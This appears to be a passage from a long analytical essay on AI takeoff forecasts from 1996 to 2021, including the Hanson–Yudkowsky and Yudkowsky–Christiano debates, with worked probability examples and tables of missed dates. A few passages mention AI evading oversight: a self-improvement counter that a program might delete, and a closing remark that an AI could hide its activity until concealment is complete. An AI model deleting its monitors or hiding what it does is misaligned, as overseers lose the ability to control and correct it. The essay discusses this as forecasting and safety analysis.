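| More | Companies take years to make use of each advance | A new AI transforms the economy within weeks |
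| Goertzel | AIs learn language and mathematics from people before they can redesign themselves | An AI that barely understands language redesigns itself |

In 2002, very little of this evidence was available, and people did not even agree on whether AI was progressing. Kurzweil cited speech recognition and hundreds of narrow programs as signs of progress. In April, Jones imagined that a superintelligence had secretly moved humanity into a simulation, where AI researchers were puzzled that they had everything they needed but still had no AI. Yudkowsky replied, "Suure AI has stagnated for fifty years. Suuuure." He could joke about this because many people thought the field had stagnated.

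Stagnation counts against a theory only to the extent that the theory predicts something else. In an example with invented figures, somebody in 2002 considers three forecasts equally likely: a gradual transition by about 2030, a sudden one by about 2030, and none until much later. They give a year as quiet as 2002 a 60% chance under the gradual forecast and a 95% chance under each of the others. After the quiet year, the probability of the gradual forecast falls from 33% to 24%, and the other two rise to 38% each.

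Both a believer in a sudden takeoff and someone who thought AI was centuries away could fairly say that their view predicted a year without large advances, and that such a year was evidence against Kurzweil. The quiet year therefore doesn't change the relative odds of those two views, and gives no reason to think that a sudden takeoff is near.

Even against Kurzweil's forecast, the evidence was weaker than the invented figures suggest. On his curve, $1,000 bought about one part in 2.5 million of a brain's computing power in 2002, and would buy 0.16% in 2015, 6% in 2020 and all of it by about 2023. Someone who expected AI's abilities to keep pace with this share would have expected little in 2002. They would more reasonably have put the chance of a quiet year at 90% than at 60%, in which case a quiet year lowers the probability of the gradual forecast only from 33% to 32%. The two views would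 make similar predictions until the 2010s.

The same figures make "gradual" a slightly misleading description of Kurzweil's forecast. Computing power that doubles at regular intervals rises in a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but most of the increase needed to match a human brain comes in the last few years. People would see the change coming all along only if computers with a small fraction of a brain's power did things that people noticed, as Moravec's reading programs and robot vehicles had.

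Yudkowsky's forecast was harder to test from outside, since it allowed for decades of little visible progress and then a few weeks in which it would be too late to learn anything. A team building the AI should have been able to see more. In February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that 80% of the effort in building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, with 10% for self-improvement and 10% for making it Friendly. The team would therefore have a nearly complete general intelligence before it finished the part that made the AI take off. But he would not promise that even the team could rely on this. He thought he knew how to build many components that together should be sufficient for a hard takeoff, but he did not know which were necessary, so he could not rule out that one would start before the team had built them all.

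## What the expected timing meant for preparation

Among people who expected superintelligence within a few decades, the most detailed plan for the interim was Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), which predates the Singularity Institute. It proposed finishing a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky wrote that this was "not the most likely date", but he chose it as the probable deadline for getting AI to work before more destructive technologies arrived, above all nanotechnological weapons.

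### A race with nanotechnology

Yudkowsky set the deadline by comparing when he guessed each technology would arrive if the world carried on at its current rate and none of the others came first to speed it up. His guesses were 2010 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading. AI was ten years behind nanotechnology, but he thought money and programmers could speed it up fairly easily. Uploading was thirty years behind and much harder to speed up, so he ruled out developing it before nanotechnology.

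The same figures explain why he preferred 2005. He originally put the midpoint of his curve for nanotechnology at 2012, with a 65% chance of arrival between 2007 and 2015. After news of breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier. If the whole curve moves by two years and the remaining 35% splits evenly between the two ends, nanotechnology has about an 18% chance of arriving before 2005 and a 50% chance before 2010. A seed AI finished in 2005 would then have about a four-in-five chance of arriving before nanotechnology. One finished in 2010 would have an even chance, and one finished in 2020, the date implied by the current rate, would almost certainly be too late.

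Yudkowsky expected powerful organisations to rush to develop military uses of nanotechnology and then blackmail or attack their rivals, and he thought most of humanity might die. But he admitted that he found the individual steps hard to picture, and he knew of no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or what it could do at each. He also thought it equally possible that both technologies would develop more slowly, which would have removed much of the reason to hurry. He concluded that nobody could count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020.

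He wanted people to design space stations in advance, in case nanotechnology came first, so that some of humanity could survive a war. He thought the most effective preparation would be to design a seed AI for the far more powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. Such a program could make up for its limited intelligence by searching more widely, as Deep Blue had done against Kasparov. The singularity could then follow almost as soon as those computers existed.

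An appendix to the plan explains how Yudkowsky used expected value to choose between actions, a skill he called navigation. In his example, one action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30% and to the singularity with a probability of 50%, while another lowers these to 20% and 45%. If the singularity is worth 1 and futures with neither event are worth 0, the second action is better when war is worth less than −0.5, meaning that war is more than half as bad as the singularity is good. Yudkowsky said he had never done such sums, because rough magnitudes were enough. If small changes in the figures altered the answer, he thought people should decide some other way.

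He concluded from the formula that an action matters to the extent that it shifts the probabilities, however likely the outcome was beforehand. He applied this to people who would rather reach superintelligence by uploading than by AI. If they sabotaged AI projects, they would make both routes less likely and war more likely. He didn't think people could "afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of singularity they got.

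That advice is sound only if any singularity is much better than a war. An AI that kills everyone is as bad as weapons that do, so a plan that produces AI sooner but makes it more dangerous might not improve the odds of survival.

### From an industry to a private team

The plan originally called for an AI industry, because Yudkowsky believed that no single project could afford to write a mind. Volunteers would develop an open-source AI architecture, and companies would use it to find bugs and make software cheaper to write. He noted that information technology accounted for half of capital spending in the United States, so he expected a significant saving to attract many businesses. He put the cost of getting started at about $100,000, with $300,000 available to keep the project running for at least three years.

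With such an industry, the world would have had considerable warning. Yudkowsky thought that going from almost nothing to a seed AI by 2010 could put enormous stress on the economy. He therefore wanted to speed up uses that would help people adapt, such as educational AI, and avoid those that would raise productivity fast enough to cause mass unemployment. But he was in no hurry to tell the public where this was leading. He wrote that if the project could reach the singularity without becoming a political issue, "maybe we should".

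After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note that dropped most of this plan. He wrote that the industry might be unnecessary and that the institute did not intend to develop its AI as open source. Three stages of a seed AI, which a private research team would design, replaced the long sequence of technologies. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources. He kept the old plan as a fallback.

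The change affected how much warning people could expect, though the note doesn't mention any new estimate of when nanotechnology would arrive. A small private team is harder to see than an industry selling programming tools, so when Yudkowsky later forecast that a seed AI might take off with little notice, he was partly describing his own choice of strategy.

### Getting it right the first time

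By June 2001, Yudkowsky had become much more selective about the kind of singularity he wanted. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he compared the assumptions of a cautious forecaster with those of a cautious designer. The forecaster assumes a slow takeoff, lasting months or years, and expects that people can shut down the first version if it goes wrong. The designer assumes that the AI reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours, and that the first version must get there without a single mistake that people can't undo.

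He explained the difference with a toll bridge. Its owners, to be cautious about revenue, assume that half as many people will cross as they expect, while its engineers, to be cautious about strength, assume ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. A hard takeoff is the conservative assumption in the engineers' sense. An AI designed to stay Friendly through a fast takeoff should still work in a slow one, but an AI designed for a slow takeoff may not work in a fast one.

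This reasoning is not evidence that takeoff will be fast. Yudkowsky separately said he considered an extremely rapid takeoff the most likely case, but that claim needs its own support. In a later passage quoted in *On the difference between AI research speed and AI capabilities speed*, he gave three reasons for assuming large jumps in intelligence. One was that such jumps seemed probable to him. The other two, that the assumption is conservative and that it discourages people from building AI they don't understand, are not reasons to believe the jumps will happen.

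The bridge analogy also fits designing an AI better than it fits scheduling safety work. Extra steel makes a bridge more expensive, but engineers can still finish it. A team that assumes a hard takeoff could begin next year has to leave out any safety work that takes ten years. If the takeoff then comes in twenty years, the team will have skipped its best work out of caution, even though it had time to finish it.

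Some precautions were quick to build, such as a counter for a primitive self-improving program that normally makes 1,000 improvements a day. If the program made 50,000 in 24 hours or less, the counter would page the programmers, save the program's work and shut it down. It would check the total after every improvement, because the program could change a lot in an hour. Yudkowsky thought this provided "90% of the possible functionality with 10% of the effort". It would miss a takeoff in which the improvements got better without becoming more numerous, and the program might delete the counter, mistaking it for a bug.

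If a project found itself in the middle of a hard takeoff, he wanted it to call the institute's expert on Friendliness. He feared a panic, so unless society had got used to the idea of the singularity by then, he wanted that expert to tell nobody else, "including me". So even if an AI's takeoff were slow enough for the world to hear about it, he might have advised its makers to keep quiet.

### Would more time have helped?

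Yudkowsky argued that delay would make things worse, even though it would allow more time to work on Friendliness. Better computers would eventually let any good programmer build an AI, and one might arise by accident, but making an AI Friendly would still take as much understanding as before. More computing power could also make the takeoff faster and let it start while the AI was less intelligent. He concluded that people should create Friendly AI soon after computers first became powerful enough.

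This is a good argument against an idle delay, but a weaker one against a delay that researchers use to work on the problem, because a competent engineer may be able to apply a theory that only a genius could invent. Yudkowsky himself distinguished between inventing a theory of Friendliness and applying one, and he expected to improve his own theory with time. Delay helps only if that work makes Friendliness easier more quickly than better computers make AI easier.

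He could recommend both speed and safety because he thought Friendliness would add little work. He predicted that even a rushed project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. A careful project would then finish only slightly later than a careless one. If Friendliness instead took as much work as the rest of the AI, the careful project would take about twice as long, and racing to be first would mean dropping the safety work.

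*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) proposed a more general policy, differential technological development, for reducing risks that could destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently cripple its potential. Bostrom thought that people probably could not stop a technology with large commercial potential, but could affect the order in which technologies arrived. He thought they should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. For biotechnology, this meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before biological weapons. For nanotechnology, it meant developing defences before many independent powers could mount an attack.

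Bostrom also wanted superintelligence early. He argued that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that once it existed it could advise on policy and shorten the time that dangerous nanotechnology existed without adequate defences. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, except perhaps by making uploading easier. This argument supports Yudkowsky's choice of AI over nanotechnology whether or not his dates were right.

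Bostrom's argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology assumes that superintelligence is about equally dangerous whenever it comes. In an example with invented figures, an early superintelligence has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and removes the danger from nanotechnology if it doesn't, so the chance of survival is 70%. If nanotechnology comes first, it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the delay gives researchers time to reduce the risk from superintelligence to 15%. The chance of surviving both is then 0.9 × 0.85, or about 77%, so the later superintelligence is better. If the delay didn't reduce that risk, the chance of surviving both would be 63%, and Bostrom's order would be better.

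Bostrom and Yudkowsky differed more over governments. Yudkowsky expected regulators to favour unworkable rules that sounded strict, and doubted that any law could guarantee a Friendly AI in a way a court could check. He thought Bill Joy's proposal to relinquish such technologies was impossible, because the countries and groups that ignored a ban would develop them first. He preferred to choose a good technology and help develop it, which requires no political majority. Bostrom also doubted that bans could be completely effective, but he wanted an international framework, and in an extreme case he would accept force against a country that refused to control nanotechnology.

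He thought democracies should discuss such a case in advance, because waiting for a visible demonstration of the danger "is decidedly not an option". The demonstration might be the catastrophe itself. This is a strong reason not to wait for the first disaster, but it doesn't apply to signs that people can learn from without anyone dying, such as an AI becoming good at writing programs.

### Living long enough

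Some members of the Extropians list were more worried that the transition would come too late for them. In July 2001 a 28-year-old posting as "Reason" expected to die of old age unless many people worked hard on ageing. He rejected what he called the "deus ex machina" school, people who trusted the singularity to arrive in time to save everyone. Leitl, who was almost 35, agreed and was thinking about mild calorie restriction, a diet that its followers hoped would slow ageing. He added that early adopters of new treatments can also get hurt.

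Yudkowsky said that anyone under forty need not worry, because they had "essentially" a "cast-iron guarantee" of not dying of old age. He was more concerned about whether his grandparents would make it. He thought the singularity might slip to 2020 if something unexpected went wrong, but he could not give 2030 any real probability. Somebody aged 39 in 2001 would be 68 in 2030, so if his dates were right, they would be unlikely to die of old age before the singularity. But the guarantee applied only to old age, and Yudkowsky thought the coming technologies might kill everyone.

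Reason asked for numbers. Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, pointed to Kurzweil's graphs, which he called conservative, and to news of a method for sequencing a human genome in about two hours. Reason replied that faster sequencing produces raw data more quickly but doesn't process it. Another member, John Grigg, remembered a video in which Linda Chamberlain had predicted an end to major killers such as heart disease and cancer within ten years. He hoped she was right, but the claim had surprised him.

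Yudkowsky saw no use in numerical arguments loose enough to prove anything. He relied instead on his feel for the technologies, from which he concluded that the world was "already trembling". Loose figures are a good reason to distrust a precise date, and also a reason to distrust a guarantee based on a feeling.

Reason's best argument was that futurists had a poor record of predicting both what would happen and when, so people who relied on those predictions to stay alive were taking a large risk. Working on ageing reduced that risk, because it might save their lives if the singularity came late. If it came early, they would have lost some time and money. This argument did not require a rival forecast.

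Apart from the pleasure of living them, the value of extra years depends on the chance that the transition comes during those years. Spike Jones was forty and willing to restrict his calories to gain a few more years. That October he expected a hard takeoff in about fifty years, when he would be ninety. Ten extra years could easily determine whether he lived to see it, but would make no difference to a forty-year-old who accepted Yudkowsky's dates. Life extension also reduces the harm of waiting for a safer AI, because fewer people die in the meantime.

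### When planning would be pointless

All these plans assume that people can improve the outcome by acting in advance. In the 1998 debate, Bostrom pointed out that Vinge's claim of unpredictability undermines this assumption. If people can't know anything about the world after the singularity, they can't tell whether an action taken now will make it better or worse, so they have no reason to try to influence it.

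The conclusion follows only if we assume complete ignorance, which Bostrom did not. He expected a superintelligence to keep the goals that its makers gave it. One with the goal of turning the universe into park benches would produce a very different future from one that cared about people, even if nobody could predict the methods of either. Similarly, a patient who can't predict what a good surgeon will do during an operation still has good reason to prefer the surgeon to a murderer. Even people who knew nothing about what comes after the transition would have reasons to prevent a war before it, or to avoid dying too early to see it.

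Yudkowsky accepted that there was "a core of unknowability" in the singularity but drew almost the opposite conclusion, that not knowing the future makes it more important to design the AI well. He argued that because programmers could not foresee the problems an AI would face, they could not simply give it a list of rules. They had to make it able to handle new moral problems at least as well as a human would.

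Because Yudkowsky put nine-tenths of the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2020, he objected in October 2001 to planning for 2040 and thought 2050 was not worth planning for even as a sideline.

But by his own rule of navigation, probability alone can't determine which dates to plan for. Suppose that one plan helps only if the transition comes before 2020, in which case it raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 percentage point. Another plan helps only if the transition comes later, in which case it raises that chance by 20 points. If there is a 90% chance of a transition before 2020, the early plan improves the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.9 points and the late plan improves it by 2. These figures are invented, but a late transition does leave time for slow work, such as training a generation of researchers. Ignoring a late transition makes sense only if its probability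 is tiny or if nobody can find a plan that would help much.

In June 2002 Yudkowsky accused Kurzweil of leaving no room for any action. Goertzel had defended Kurzweil for helping people understand the singularity, and thought Kurzweil wanted to nudge it in a better direction. Yudkowsky answered that Kurzweil believed in "the inevitability of his curves, not in activism". He thought Kurzweil would see it as a hole in his argument if people could make a good singularity more likely, because that would mean it might go wrong without them. Yudkowsky wanted Kurzweil to fund some brain modelling or urge students to enter relevant professions.

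But even if a curve determines when computers will be powerful enough, people still have to decide what to run on them. Knowing the timing can help them prepare, just as a town can plan its defences better if it knows the river will flood next spring. Kurzweil also denied the belief that Yudkowsky attributed to him, writing in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* that the story of the twenty-first century "has not yet been written" and that he does not consider any particular story inevitable. Yudkowsky may still have been right that Kurzweil spent his time predicting the singularity and did little to influence it.

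In Kurzweil's forecast, individuals have little influence over the date. If progress comes from thousands of small advances, cancelling one project hardly delays it. In Yudkowsky's forecast, one small team can decide the outcome, so a single programmer or donor may matter enormously. This makes his forecast more inspiring to activists, but no more likely to be true. A year earlier, Yudkowsky had himself appealed to inevitability, with an unconditional guarantee that left people worried about ageing with nothing to do.

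### Starting now or waiting for a sign

How much the timing matters to a plan depends on how long the plan takes. In this example, which uses invented figures, a safety project has a 20% chance of taking seven years, a 60% chance of taking ten and a 20% chance of taking thirteen. The team can start now or wait for a visible sign that superintelligence is coming. The table shows the team's chance of finishing in time.

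| Superintelligence arrives in | Start now | Wait, and get no warning | Wait, and get twelve years' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 20 years | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 40 years | 100% | 0% | 80% |

In the first row, twelve years' warning means the sign appeared four years ago, so the earliest a team that has not yet begun can start is today. In the other rows, the team starts when the sign appears, in eight or 28 years, and finishes in time unless the project takes thirteen years.

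An early date makes the project more urgent. If superintelligence is eight years away, starting two years late reduces the chance of success from 20% to zero. If it is twenty years away, the same delay makes no difference. But an early date also makes the project a poor choice, because it will probably fail even if the team starts today. A three-year project that does a third as much good would be better, since the team would certainly finish it. Yudkowsky's improvements counter is work of this kind. Someone sure of an early date should therefore hurry, but also give up on some of the most thorough work.

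The table omits what the team could learn from the sign, so it makes waiting look worse than it is. Suppose a project begun now has a 50% chance of addressing the kind of AI that people eventually build, while one begun after the sign has a 90% chance. If superintelligence is twenty or forty years away, starting now gives a 50% chance of a useful result in time. Waiting gives a 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, chance if the sign comes, and no chance if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore better only if the team is at least 69% sure that the sign will come.

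A team that has the resources for two projects can start one now and begin again if the sign shows that it was working on the wrong kind of AI. With twelve years' warning, this raises the chance of success to 86%.

If Kurzweil was right, the team could expect a long warning and might reasonably save its money. If Yudkowsky was right, it should start at once, because even the AI's own programmers might get no notice. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, from later in the debate, also connects timing to preparation. In a slow takeoff, people can test AIs slightly below the human level and involve governments, so they don't have to get everything right in advance.

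People still have to recognise the sign when it comes. If superintelligence is twenty years away, they have twelve years of warning. If they spend the first three arguing over whether it is coming, the team has nine years left, and its chance of finishing falls from 80% to 20%.

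## Missed dates and sharper definitions, 2005 to 2024

Superintelligence had not arrived by the end of 2020, so the mailing-list forecasts with the earliest dates were wrong. Others have deadlines that are still years away.

| Forecaster | Forecast | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, before 2001 | Failed |
| Clemmensen, 1996 | A singularity within ten years | Failed |
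| Yudkowsky, 2001 | A singularity between 2005 and 2020, with 90% probability | Failed |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Enough knowledge of the brain by 2012 to copy its methods | Failed |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI in the first third of the century | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Machines with the full range of human abilities by about 2048 | Open |

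A table like this makes forecasts of early dates look worse than forecasts of late ones, because a forecast for 2048 can't be proved wrong in 2026. Yudkowsky's error also stands out because he gave a probability. Well-judged 90% ranges should still miss one time in ten, so this miss alone doesn't prove that he was overconfident. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) describes a second miss. In 1999 he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and his hurry to build AI depended on that guess. The essay warns against relying too heavily on his judgement. It deliberately selects bad predictions, and its author concedes that a full survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky.

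Hardware reached the predicted speeds on time. By 2005 the fastest supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. Bostrom had predicted that computers would reach his upper estimate, 10¹⁷ operations per second, between 2015 and 2024. Summit, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed it in June 2018 with 1.2 × 10¹⁷ on the standard test for supercomputers. From December 1997 to June 2018, the top speed doubled about every 15 months. But neither machine had a program that could think like a person. The forecasters had calculated when the hardware would be ready but had only guessed when the software would be, and that guess was too early.

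### What the forecasters said afterwards

In January 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of only one person who expected a singularity in 2006, Dan Clemmensen. Clemmensen replied that people should be careful with the date because it was arbitrary. In 1996 he had predicted a singularity within ten years, and 2006 was when the ten years ran out. He still considered his guess "not completely ridiculous", and he noticed that everybody who had changed a forecast had moved it earlier, towards his own.

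He had two explanations for why 2002 looked ordinary. If exponential change drives the singularity, most people will not see it in the data until it has nearly arrived. If only one breakthrough is missing, an individual or a small group could supply it without warning, and the breakthrough needed gets smaller as computers improve. Either explanation might be true, but both would explain an uneventful year equally well in 1996, 2006 or 2026.

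*Futurist Thought and Singularity*, a web page whose owner goes by Mishka, observes instead that people tend to push their predictions further into the future as time passes. Around 1998, Mishka made a "gut-feeling estimate" that the necessary technology would arrive between late 2010 and late 2014. On 25 December 2010, as that period began, Mishka decided to stick to the estimate. Small teams could now build software much faster by joining ready-made parts, machine learning tools were free and easy to use, and computers already seemed powerful enough. Mishka expected these trends to combine to produce programs that could write programs.

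In May 2020 Mishka added that the singularity had obviously not happened. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on examples, had taken off in about December 2012, in the middle of the predicted period, but nobody had an artificial software engineer or researcher yet. In December 2022 Mishka wrote that GPT-3, a large language model, had appeared a few weeks after the May 2020 note. Computers could now write reasonably decent programs from a description in ordinary language, and Mishka thought "we might be really, really close now".

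This record is more informative than a missed date alone because Mishka also predicted how the change would come about. The expected route, through programs that write programs, held up much better than the date. The notes also show that feeling close to general AI is weak evidence of being close. Mishka thought it was almost there in 2010, and in 2020 quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber saying the same.

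By 2008, Bostrom had explained that he was arguing one side of the case. Yudkowsky went further and disowned his work from before 2003. But according to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he wrote about those years mainly to explain why he had taken so long to see how dangerous AI might be. The essay's author knew of nothing he had published about the missed dates.

### One project or the whole economy

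A missed date is weak evidence about how long takeoff will last once it starts. Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to that question in a series of blog posts in November 2008, ten years after their argument on the Extropians list. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

Hanson started with an imaginary company, UberTool. People often use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes these improvements form a loop. When the loop is short, the whole set of tools can improve quickly. UberTool plans to improve its tools this way in private, selling almost nothing, until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human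 history that had substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that his team use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson doubted that the team would have done much better even if it had been able to visit the future and see modern software, because tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If AI is like that, most of the progress will come from the whole economy, and no single project will get far ahead of it.

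Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop had been too weak. He focused on "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. A better text editor saves an engineer some time but doesn't improve the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer for the next round.

Engelbart is only one case, and he ran short of money, so his failure can't prove that no project will ever pull ahead. Hanson's list of conditions that affect how far the winner beats its rivals is more helpful, and Yudkowsky agreed with every item. The margin grows if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if winning once brings resources that help in the next round. It shrinks if rivals can copy each other's methods, share standards or need each other's products. Hanson thought the winners' advantage was smaller in the farming and industrial revolutions than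 in earlier innovations, mainly because information leaked more easily. An outsider can check most of these conditions in a real industry without first deciding whether AI is more like the computer mouse or the brain.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Hanson stressed accumulated knowledge and computing power, while Yudkowsky stressed the mind's basic design. In a live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky described a few programmers who find some deep insights, work on them for a while, and end up with "a brain in a box in a basement" that can reprogram itself. Earlier, when Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, he suggested that economic output might rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, once the AI had nanotechnology.

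Yudkowsky's evidence for the importance of architecture was mostly biological. A human genome takes up less than a gigabyte. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brain design as people, yet there is no science in which greater knowledge lets them outperform people. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* argues that evidence of this kind is much too weak for so extreme a prediction, and that progress since 2008 fits Hanson's side better because it has taken huge amounts of data and computing power.

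The point about the basement is fair, but Hanson did not foresee deep learning either, since he expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains. The genome argument is partly right. It shows that a learner can have a short description, as the programs that train modern AI do, but not that the learner can do without long and expensive training.

Yudkowsky also had an argument that doesn't depend on brains. When an AI's improvements feed back into its ability to improve, he expected progress either to die out or to accelerate sharply. A gentle takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which would be a coincidence. Growth is perfectly steady only if the difficulty factor, *d*, is exactly 2, and that would indeed be odd. But over a limited period, growth can look steady even if *d* is only close to 2. If the first doubling takes two years, five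 doublings take nine years when *d* is 1.9 and eleven years when it is 2.1. Someone living through either would call it gradual, so the coincidence does not have to be nearly as exact as Yudkowsky supposed.

### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to reduce the dispute to one quantity, the additional intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. A chain reaction grows if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron, and dies out if this average, *k*, is below 1. In Fermi's reactor *k* reached 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes.

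The reaction grew so slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from atoms that took a while to break down. The prompt neutrons alone gave a *k* of 0.9946, too low to keep the reaction going. If they had given a *k* of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the fourteen doublings that took 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes for AI:

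- In an intelligence fizzle, *k* is below 1. Each gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so an AI that reinvests its gains gets almost nothing from the second round.
- In an intelligence combustion, *k* is slightly above 1. No AI contributes more than a small part of the world's research, and growth speeds up as AIs take over more of the economy's work. Yudkowsky attributed this view roughly to Hanson.
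- In an intelligence explosion, the prompt *k* is well above 1. An AI rewrites its software or gets hold of more computers, and becomes much more intelligent before anyone has to build a new chip factory.

An intelligence explosion would fizzle if an AI's improvement equaled the natural logarithm of the work it put in. From 1,000 units of work, it would gain 6.908 units. If it added these to the original 1,000 and tried again, it would gain 6.915, barely more than the first time.

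The reactor analogy separates the size of a return from the delay before it arrives. People often conflated the two in earlier debates. Max More's experiments and company reorganisations are like the delayed neutrons, since they limit how fast a loop can run even when each cycle produces more than the last. But a constant *k* above 1 produces exponential growth, the same pattern as a *d* of 2. The reactor therefore shows how fast steady growth can be, and gives no reason to expect doubling times to shorten.

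Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, and that nobody knew enough about intelligence to calculate *k* as Fermi had. His main evidence against a fizzle was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains had not become exponentially harder for natural selection to produce. He called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It also covers brains only up to the human level, while the dispute is about what happens beyond it. He proposed that each side write down its curve for returns on investment and say which curves history had already ruled out.

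### The crossover point

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The moderate class covers both a hard takeoff of three months and a soft one of several years.

He expressed the speed as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

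Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system supplies all the effort itself, its intelligence grows exponentially. Growth can be faster than that only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, or if the effort grows faster than the intelligence.

The effort to improve an AI system comes partly from people and partly from the system itself. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point beyond which the system contributes most of it. In an example with invented figures, outside researchers supply 100 units of effort a month. If the AI doubles its own contribution from 10 units to 20, the total rises from 110 to 120, a 9% increase. Doubling from 100 to 200, at the crossover, raises the total by 50%, and doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it by 91%. An AI's contribution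 can therefore double several times with little visible effect on the pace of research, before further doublings have a large effect.

This helps with the question of warning, because a laboratory can in principle measure what share of its research its machines are doing. But nobody can measure recalcitrance in advance by examining a machine, and Bostrom's case for a fairly fast takeoff depends on recalcitrance staying low.

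Most AI researchers expected a slower transition to superintelligence. In the surveys that Bostrom reported, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* summarises, respondents put the probability of human-level AI at 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. They gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI, and a 75% chance that it would follow within 30 years. That leaves 65% for a gap of two to 30 years, and 25% for a longer gap or for superintelligence never arriving.

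### Measuring takeoff by world output

To apply any of these definitions, someone must recognise human-level AI or measure intelligence. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, instead used world output, which economists already publish. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise.

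To double in *n* years, output has to grow by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year.

| World output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years, roughly the pace of the early 2020s | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The question is whether the world economy will grow at 19% or more a year for about four years before it doubles in a single year. Even the slow case would be far outside experience, because an economy growing at 19% a year grows as much in four years as it usually does in a generation.

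The two invented worlds below have the same first and last years.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff, growth | 3% | 6% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 45% | 70% | 100% |
| Fast takeoff, growth | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 7% | 10% | 15% | 25% | 100% |

In the slow world, output more than doubles between the start of year 4 and the end of year 7. In the fast world, output grows by at most 69% in any four-year period before year 10. By the start of year 10, output is 6.6 times its initial level in the slow world and twice its initial level in the fast world. This is why Christiano could write that a slow takeoff means AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner", and why readers who find the word "slow" reassuring have misunderstood him.

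His main argument was that people can nearly always build a slightly worse version of something before they build the thing itself. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, so the transformation should begin before superintelligence arrives.

### The exchange of 2021

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky worked through Christiano's essay in a chat, and the two then argued about it directly. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), they disagree even about the word "sooner". Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's comparison holds the date of superintelligence fixed, as the two worlds above do. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so the large effects they predict may also come later. Both are right, because Christiano was counting back from superintelligence and Yudkowsky was counting forward from 2021.

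Yudkowsky agreed that earlier, weaker versions would exist, but thought they would have much less effect. He compared them to Fermi's reactor an hour before it became self-sustaining, when it was almost there, and to the Wright brothers' prototypes, none of which was an aeroplane that flew at a fifth of the speed of their first. He expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds.

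He also explained why AI capability could rise steadily while economic output barely moved. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if regulators take months to approve it. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to wait until it could hide everything.

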